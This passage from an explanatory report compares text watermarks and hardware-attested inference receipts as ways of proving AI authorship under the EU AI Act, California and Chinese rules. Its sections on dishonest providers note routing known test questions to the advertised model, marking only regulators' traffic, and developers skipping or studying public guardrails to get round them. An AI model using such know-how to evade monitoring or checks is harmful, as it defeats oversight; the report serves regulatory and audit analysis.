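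The requirements also depend on how the provider delivers the text. An answer in a chat window is free-form, but if the user exports it as a PDF or Word file, the provider must add signed and time-stamped metadata recording that an AI generated it. The code encourages providers to name the system and the company in this metadata, and allows them to add the model's version. An inference receipt contains a model hash, so it could perhaps be part of the signed metadata, but the file would still need the watermark.

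Providers may also log their output so they can look up suspicious text later. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft of the European Commission's code, from December 2025, required logging "where necessary", whereas the final code makes it optional. A log can supplement the other marks or make detection cheaper, but the code does not accept it as sufficient alone. The provider must limit the log to the model's output and give users control over what it stores and for how long.

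Every signatory must offer a detector that is free for most users, and open to the general public if the public may see the content. The code makes a temporary exception for watermarks in free-form text, because their weaker results could mislead untrained users. Providers may restrict detectors for these watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need, including authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations. The exception allows a restriction like Anthropic's private preview, provided that eligible experts get access.

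On request, the detector must issue a digitally signed result containing a hash of the tested text, the time and an identifier for the detector. This result records the test, not how the text was produced. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises text the provider marked earlier, which in practice means keeping the old watermark keys. A provider that shuts its detector down without a replacement must hand the detector over to the authorities.

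### Deadlines and signatories

The EU gave older systems four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026, by adding a paragraph to Article 111 of the Act. Providers don't have to mark output generated before 2 August, when the duty began.

Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way to query one another's detectors, embed a public "signpost" in the content that names the right detector, or run a shared detector. The code also accepts other solutions that work comparably well. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, fact-checkers currently have to upload images by hand to each AI provider's system.

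By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission (2026) lists large developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Cohere already attaches an attestation certificate to every answer from its encrypted service, and by signing it has also committed to watermarking. Amazon and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

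A company that has not signed the code can comply by other means, but it has to show that they are adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the code's, and warns that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information. If a company builds its system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises it. National authorities supervise most other providers, so a smaller company with an unusual marking method might have to defend that method in several countries.

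### The case for an attestation-only provider

Suppose a provider runs a public chatbot inside TEEs, issues an inference receipt for every answer and adds no watermark. Neither the code's rules for providers nor the guidelines' chapter on marking mentions hardware attestation, so whether this provider complies is a matter of interpretation. An authority or court could decide differently.

The Act gives the provider a decent starting point for arguing that attestation complies. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples of marking techniques, including watermarks, metadata, logging, fingerprints and cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity. A receipt signed inside an attested TEE fits the last description well, and the European Commission accepts that provenance methods may be used to comply with Article 50(2). An authority also can't reject receipts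 merely because the provider stores them apart from the text, since logs are stored that way too and the recital includes logging.

The code is less favourable to attestation alone. Its glossary defines marking as adding a marker to the content or embedding one in it, so a receipt in the provider's files doesn't qualify. But this definition doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed the code.

Receipts also have strengths under the four requirements. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, so one company's software could verify every company's receipts once the companies agreed on a format. The European Commission's code counts resistance to forgery as part of robustness, and providers have to test whether someone could copy a mark or tamper with it to misrepresent where content came from. A receipt exposes small changes in the text that a watermark detector would miss.

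### Why it would probably fail

The main obstacle is the duty to make AI-generated text detectable. People who see the passage on the website must be able to find out that an AI generated it, but they don't have the receipt.

The provider could offer a service that hashes text that a reader submits and looks for a receipt with the same hash. But an excerpt or a reformatted copy would not match, and the reader would wrongly conclude that there was no record of the text coming from an AI.

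This is also why receipts do badly on robustness. Under the European Commission's code, marks should withstand ordinary changes such as replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. Today's watermarks don't reliably survive all of these either, and the law requires robustness only as far as it is feasible. But a watermark often survives a light edit, while a text with any change no longer matches its hash.

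Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all watermark text in commercial products, so the provider could hardly argue that nothing better is feasible for plain text. Cost is also a weak excuse, because a watermark is cheaper than attestation.

The Commission's definition of the state of the art also counts against the provider, though less decisively. Receipts for large models are still at the demonstration stage, so they aren't yet accepted good practice. That doesn't make them unlawful, because the remark about experimental research limits what providers must adopt and doesn't forbid a new technique that meets the requirements.

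An attestation-only provider could fairly complain of unequal treatment. The guidelines say that detection must be available to anyone who may see the content, yet most readers can't test a text for Claude's watermark, and the Commission considers a code that permits this restriction adequate. However, the exception covers only watermark detectors for free-form text and is meant to end when better detectors appear. Qualifying journalists and researchers can also test an edited passage from the website today without a receipt. An attestation-only provider could not offer them this, even if it gave them full access to its verification software.

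A company might keep its model's answers and search them for similar text. This would make edited copies much easier to find, but the search would detect the text, and the receipts would only confirm that the log was genuine. The code rules out logging as the sole technique. A company that hasn't signed the code could still defend relying on logging alone, since Recital 133 mentions logging, but its gap analysis would have to explain why the code's drafters were wrong. A signatory would also have a problem with users' control over the log, because a user who has a stored answer deleted also removes the evidence that a reader would need.

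### A certificate that the drafters dropped

The second draft of the code, published in March 2026 as the European Commission's *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), encouraged providers to let users download a "provenance certificate" for free text, a digitally signed file containing a certified copy of the answer. A user could have shown it to a third party to prove which AI system the text came from. The certificate required no secure chip, so the third party would have had to trust the provider's signature.

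The final code no longer includes the certificate. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) calls the certificate an alternative to text watermarking, but the March draft made it an optional extra and already required a watermark on all but very short text. So even when the drafters recommended signed records, they did not regard them as a substitute for a watermark. The certificate's removal therefore doesn't show that they thought such records useless.

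The European Commission's final code also makes it easier to use new techniques. Both the March draft and the final code let signatories replace the prescribed marks with an alternative, possibly a single technique, if it performs at least as well on all four requirements. The draft required independently verified benchmarks as proof, but the final code accepts a company's own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities. A signatory could use this option for attestation, but its tests would have to include edited text, on which attestation receipts fail.

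### Where attestation might be enough

A provider that relies on attestation alone is more likely to comply if its text never reaches the public. The European Commission's code allows a provider to restrict detection to a limited group of readers if effective safeguards keep the content from spreading further. For example, if an assistant drafts internal memos for a bank, the bank could largely solve the detectability problem by storing each memo with its receipt, so that every employee who reads the memo can check it.

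Even then the outcome is uncertain. The memos are not strictly technical, so the exemption for industrial output would not apply, and an employee might edit one before passing it on. The code's other concession accepts a single layer of metadata, but only for AI built into physical products such as a car's navigation system. A provider of office software could argue by analogy that a closed system needs less robust marks, but the argument is untested and the provider would risk a fine if it failed.

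The duty has covered the whole market only since 2 December 2026, so practice has had little time to develop. The European Commission plans to revise its guidelines in light of enforcement and court rulings. According to the questions and answers in its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a later version could accept attestation if the technology matures.

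### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. Each disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool. The state passed the law in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's duty starts.

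A chatbot that produces only text can therefore comply with the Californian law using attestation, a watermark or neither. If the chatbot also makes pictures, a receipt on the provider's server would not be enough, because the law requires the disclosure to be in the picture and as hard to remove as technically feasible. Signed metadata or an image watermark would be the natural choice. AB 853 also requires large online platforms to detect and show provenance data from 2027, but this doesn't extend the marking requirement to text.

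China's rules cover text. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the internet regulator and three other government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September of that year. They rely mainly on visible labels. A chatbot's provider has to place words or a symbol at the beginning or end of the text, at a suitable point within it, or in the interface around it. If users can download or export the text, the file must also contain the label.

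Files also need a hidden label in their metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A visible label is easier to delete than a watermark, so the measures prohibit people from maliciously removing or forging labels.

An attestation-only provider would also fail the Chinese test, because a receipt puts no visible label on the text. The Chinese system does require records stored apart from the text in one case. If a user asks for text without the visible label, the provider may supply it after making clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the text and keep that log for at least six months.

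## What can each scheme prove to a regulator?

A provider can mark its text as the law requires and a regulator may still be unable to prove what it needs to prove. The table lists six claims that a regulator might want to establish about the 200-token passage or the company suspected of generating it. "Receipt" means an inference receipt that passes every check, from the chip maker's root certificate down to the hash of the answer.

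| Claim | Watermark | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The passage came from company X's system | Yes, as a probability | Yes, if someone produces the receipt and the original answer |
| These exact weights produced it | No | Yes, if the regulator trusts the software that hashed them |
| The company served the model it advertised | No | Yes, for answers that have receipts |
| No AI wrote the passage | No | No |
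| The company marks all its output | Partly, through sampling | No |
| The text is unchanged since generation | No | Yes, from the moment of signing |

### The passage came from company X's system

The strength of a watermark match depends partly on how likely the claim was before anyone ran the test. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of company X's marked passages and has a false positive rate of 0.000037. A match is then about 21,600 times likelier for a marked passage than for an unmarked one:

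0.80 / 0.000037 ≈ 21,600

If 1,000 of 10 million web texts came from company X, the prior chance that any one of them did is 1 in 10,000. The detector flags 800 of those 1,000 texts and about 370 of the others, so a flagged text has a 68 percent chance of having come from the company. If the prior chance were 1 in 10, perhaps because the website's publisher pays for the company's service, a flag would raise it above 99.9 percent.

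| Chance before the test | After a match, false positive rate 0.000037 | After a match, false positive rate 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 68 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 99.5 percent | 45 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 99.96 percent | 90 percent |

The 80 percent comes from OpenAI's tests, which had a false positive target of 1 percent. The 0.000037 is the theoretical value from the green-list example. The right-hand column uses OpenAI's 1 percent target. At that rate, one in ten matches would be wrong even among passages the regulator already had some reason to suspect.

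Forged marks can cause more false positives than chance does. If 1 in 1,000 of the other texts in the search carried a forged mark, the detector would flag about 10,000 more texts, and the 68 percent would fall to 7 percent. Nobody knows the rate of forgery, and it could differ greatly between school essays and texts planted to embarrass the company.

A genuine mark can also have an indirect source. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls its watermark "radioactive" because a model trained on marked text picks up some of the pattern. A match could therefore come from a rival's model that learned from company X's output. Even when the mark comes from the company's own model, it may not show who wrote the text. Anthropic says a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

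A different text will not match the hash in a receipt by chance. But in Tsyrulnikov's format, the software fills in the issuing company's name as a line of text, and no other evidence in the receipt confirms it. The regulator has to connect the receipt to company X through the model hash or through proof that the company operates the chip. The model hash alone is not enough if someone has stolen the weights and is running them elsewhere.

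### These exact weights produced it

An ordinary watermark can't prove which of a service's models produced a text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a service may use the same watermark for several models.

Most text watermarks carry no message, so a detector can only report whether the pattern is there. *PURA* (2026) proposes a "multi-bit" watermark that could also record who generated a text, when, and with which version of a model. This would help a regulator trace the text, but the provider decides what the message contains, so a version number in the watermark is only the provider's own claim about which version it used.

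If the signer is dishonest, an ordinary digital signature proves only that the signer signed. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes attaching a signed statement to each answer from an AI company's API. The statement ties the answer to the customer's request but, according to Guan, does not prove which exact model weights were used. An individual draft on the IETF's website describes a similar "Provenance Seal", which binds a model's name, the provider's identity and a time to the exact bytes of an answer.

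An inference receipt offers more, because the model hash comes from reviewed software inside a TEE and not from the provider's own word.

### The company served the model it advertised

A provider can save money by advertising a large model and answering some requests with a smaller or compressed one. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and almost 46 percent of the endpoints it evaluated failed a check of the model's identity.

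Cai and colleagues tested whether a customer could tell from the text alone that a provider had swapped in a different model. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from compressed versions of the same models, and accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than chance. Earlier work had reached about 98 percent when telling apart entirely different models. Asking a model about itself revealed its family at best, and fewer than 5 percent of questions about its size or compression got a reliable answer. A statistical comparison of many answers did better with large models, but failed when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests.

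A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Token probabilities are better evidence than text, but providers can stop publishing them, and the customer needs a copy of the real model for comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that TEEs are the most robust remedy, if providers adopt them and customers can verify the model hashes. More recent work still seeks methods that need only visible text. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor uses secret information to check models' summaries of their reasoning.

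Receipts are well suited to this claim because the customer who has the complaint also received the answer. If the answer came with a receipt, the customer can compare the model hash in it with the one the company published. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove in court, after an accident, that the model driving it had passed an audit. The paper's prototype, which ran a compressed model on ordinary processors, was slow and expensive to run.

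Random audits can catch a company that cheats often. *IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10 percent of requests. At that rate, 44 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation, if the auditor could judge each request perfectly. The assumption fits a company that cheats to cut its computing bill, but a company that wants to hide the origin of one passage only has to cheat once.

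### No AI wrote the passage

Neither scheme can establish this, because the passage could have come from another company's model or a downloaded one.

A negative test is some evidence that company X's marked system did not produce the passage, but editing can weaken that evidence. If the regulator starts with a 50 percent chance that the system produced it, and the detector catches 80 percent of marked passages, a negative result lowers that chance to 17 percent. After someone has changed a quarter of the words, however, OpenAI's detector catches only 17 percent of marked passages, so a negative result would lower the chance only to about 45 percent.

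A missing receipt proves even less than a missing watermark. A person may have written the passage, but it may also have come from a chip that can't attest or a provider that issues no receipts. The customer may have deleted the receipt, or the company may be withholding it. Unlike with a watermark, the regulator can't work out the odds, because it doesn't know how often an AI answer has a receipt that somebody is willing to produce.

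Some software platforms try to establish human involvement directly. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of unreliable AI-written security reports, describes a move towards having researchers sign their reports with authenticated keys. The survey warns that a signature proves who submitted a report but not that the report is true. The signature also wouldn't prove that the person wrote the report without AI.

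### The company marks all its output

A regulator can test whether a company watermarks its products' answers by requesting answers and running the watermark detector on them. If 300 long answers all carried the mark, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the company left fewer than 1 percent of such answers unmarked.

The test is much weaker with short answers. A detector that catches 80 percent of marked passages should find about 240 marks in 300 fully marked passages. If the company left 5 percent unmarked, the expected number would be 228. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7, so a regulator could easily miss the difference with one sample of this size.

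The sample also has to include text generated with unusual settings and text sent to ordinary customers. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, may not mark its text reliably at an unusual temperature, and a test with the default settings would miss this. A company that recognised the regulator's account could also mark everything it sent there and leave other customers' text unmarked, much as a dishonest provider can use the right model only for known test questions.

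Even if every receipt is valid, a regulator can't tell from them whether the provider has disclosed all its answers, because each receipt covers only one answer. A provider could run some machines with attestation and others without it, then send any requests it didn't want documented to the machines without it. It could also issue a receipt for every answer and later hand over only the convenient ones.

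Tsyrulnikov suggests several ways to close this gap. Providers could be required to submit every receipt to a public log, use counters that never go backwards, or publish a list of the receipts from each session. The customer's software could also require proof that the log contains the receipt. In Guan's system, a customer can mark attestation as required, and the server should then return an error if it can't attest the answer.

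A measure that depends on the customer works only if the customer wants evidence, and a propagandist would prefer that no receipt existed. For such a customer, the provider has to be responsible for the receipts, and somebody has to compare their number with an independent measure of the provider's traffic, such as its billing records.

### The text is unchanged since generation

Only a receipt can support this claim, since a watermark often survives light edits.

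Long answers usually reach the user in pieces, and a dishonest intermediary could drop one. *AEX* detects this with a chain of hashes. The server numbers and hashes each piece, then hashes the result together with the chain so far. If someone removes, reorders or alters a piece, the final hash no longer matches. An intermediary that changes an answer for a good reason, such as blacking out personal data, can sign a statement linking the old version to the new one.

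Guan's prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, and checking an answer typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The answers came from a simulator on a single computer, so the tests show that the protocol works as designed but give little evidence of how it would perform in a large commercial service.

Under Tsyrulnikov's format, the guarantee covers only the version of the answer that the software selects to hash and sign, which may differ from what the model produced. If a filter deletes a warning before hashing, the receipt will confirm the text without the warning.

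### What an inspector must hold and trust

To learn more from a receipt than that the holder of some key signed it, an inspector needs the items in this table.

| What the inspector must hold | What it helps establish | Whom the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The complete original answer | The receipt belongs to this text | Nobody, since the hash would expose a change |
| The attestation report with the receipt's public key | Software in a TEE held the signing key | The chip maker and whoever has physical control of the machine |
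| Certificates, revocation lists and security versions from that time | The chip was genuine and up to date | The chip maker |
| The expected measurement and a review of the source code | The software hashed the weights and answer it actually used | The reviewer |
| The reference hash for the model | The hash belongs to a named model | Whoever registered the hash |
| Separate evidence about the GPU | The GPU was in its protected mode | The GPU maker |
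| A trusted timestamp | The receipt existed by a certain date | The timestamp service |

An inspector may still learn which model wrote the text if the timestamp is missing. But if nobody has reviewed the software, the signed model hash doesn't establish which model ran, because an unknown program could have signed any number.

The reference hash may be the hardest item to obtain independently. *PAL\*M*, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, has the checker get such values from a "trusted authority" and gives Intel and NVIDIA as examples. Those companies can vouch for their own hardware, but not for which hash belongs to a closed model like Claude. An official register of model hashes could serve as that authority, but the provider would still have to supply honest entries.

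The assumption about physical control is the most likely to fail in an investigation, because a provider that runs its own servers could carry out an attack like TEE.fail. Tsyrulnikov warns that if the hardware is compromised, none of a receipt's guarantees about the TEE hold.

### Proof-of-guardrail

A valid attestation can also prove less than its audience assumes. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, focusing on guardrails, which are programs that check what an AI agent receives, does or writes. A developer may promise to use a guardrail and then skip it to save money, and users cannot tell.

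In one system, a public program containing the guardrail runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the program's measurement covers the guardrail's code. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. For each request, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. A user can then verify that the response passed through that guardrail.

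The team tried this with two guardrails for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro system. One guardrail looked for harmful content and the other checked facts through web searches. To simulate cheating, the team changed the guardrail code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. These tests show that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware.

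Running the guardrail and generating the response each took 25 to 38 percent longer in a TEE than without one, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times as much as a small machine that could run the agent without this protection.

Jin and colleagues say that nobody should interpret or advertise the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the one for harmful content caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also study it and find ways around it. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof while giving users false advice. A flaw in the surrounding program might also let the agent bypass the guardrail. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers good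 practice.

The proof also doesn't identify the model's weights. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the weights were never inside the attested machine. A regulator could confirm that the final text had passed a filter, but would have to rely on the service's claim about which model wrote it.

### Privacy

Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or their chats. If a passage tests positive, the regulator learns that Claude was probably involved but can't trace the text to a customer.

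This protection comes from the design Anthropic chose, and other watermarks may lack it. A multi-bit mark like PURA's could identify the user who generated a text, which would help a company trace a leak to an employee but could also expose an anonymous critic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU marking duty concerns how content was created, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator to meet that duty.

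Detectors create another privacy problem. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance team that is allowed to test a company's published reports. With an unrestricted detector, the team could also test employees' internal documents, legal drafts or confidential strategy memos, and learn who had used AI.

A receipt or a stored answer doesn't have to name the user either, but each belongs to one request. If the provider's records connect that request to an account, someone with those records can trace the passage to a person. The receipt has separate hashes for the prompt and the answer, so a regulator could limit the intrusion by asking only for the answer. The regulator would then learn which text the software had signed without reading the prompt.

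The same key signs every receipt from one running copy of the software, so an observer with many receipts can link them to the same machine and see from the timestamps when people used it. A provider can make linking harder by changing keys often, but it must then attest each new key. Guan notes that the records of changes to an answer can also reveal which intermediaries handled it and what kind of policy they applied.

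### Should attestation replace watermarks?

A short literature search found no author who argues that hardware attestation should fully replace text watermarks. Most published authors favour combining several kinds of evidence, although few discuss inference receipts specifically.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls watermarking promising, especially in combination with digital signatures or blockchain-based attestation. It adds that this shifts the uncertainty from statistics to trust in infrastructure rather than removing it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) expects that watermarks and signed provenance records together could give robust evidence of a model's involvement in a document. Its example of signed records is Content Credentials, which don't require a secure chip.

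In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) write that watermarking "complements, but cannot replace" proof of how a developer trained a model. They want to combine hardware attestation with provenance records and cryptographic proofs, since a TEE alone can't settle disputes about which training data a developer used. Their argument is about how a model was trained, so it gives little guidance on how to mark the model's answers.

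*SPRINT* (2025), which deals with generated images, accepts that attested execution can in principle give stronger guarantees than evidence drawn from the output. But it objects that attestation requires much more from whoever runs the model and may be too slow for some services. Its method identifies a model from traces in its images, without the provider's help, and the paper presents this as a complement to attestation.

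Some writers consider signatures more important. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) called for signed provenance as "one of the many steps" the industry could take against harm. The blog post *Sign Your Outputs* (2026) argues that AI companies should sign every answer with their own keys, so that anyone could check which model produced a quoted text. Its scheme explicitly uses no outside attestation service, so readers would have to trust the company's signature.

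*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* comes closest to making a case for replacing watermarks, but it covers only code and security reports. The survey argues that watermarking can corrupt code by forcing the model to choose a wrong name or command, and it prefers signatures by human researchers. This objection applies to watermarks that ban tokens outright, but it is much weaker against the soft green-list method and SynthID-Text.
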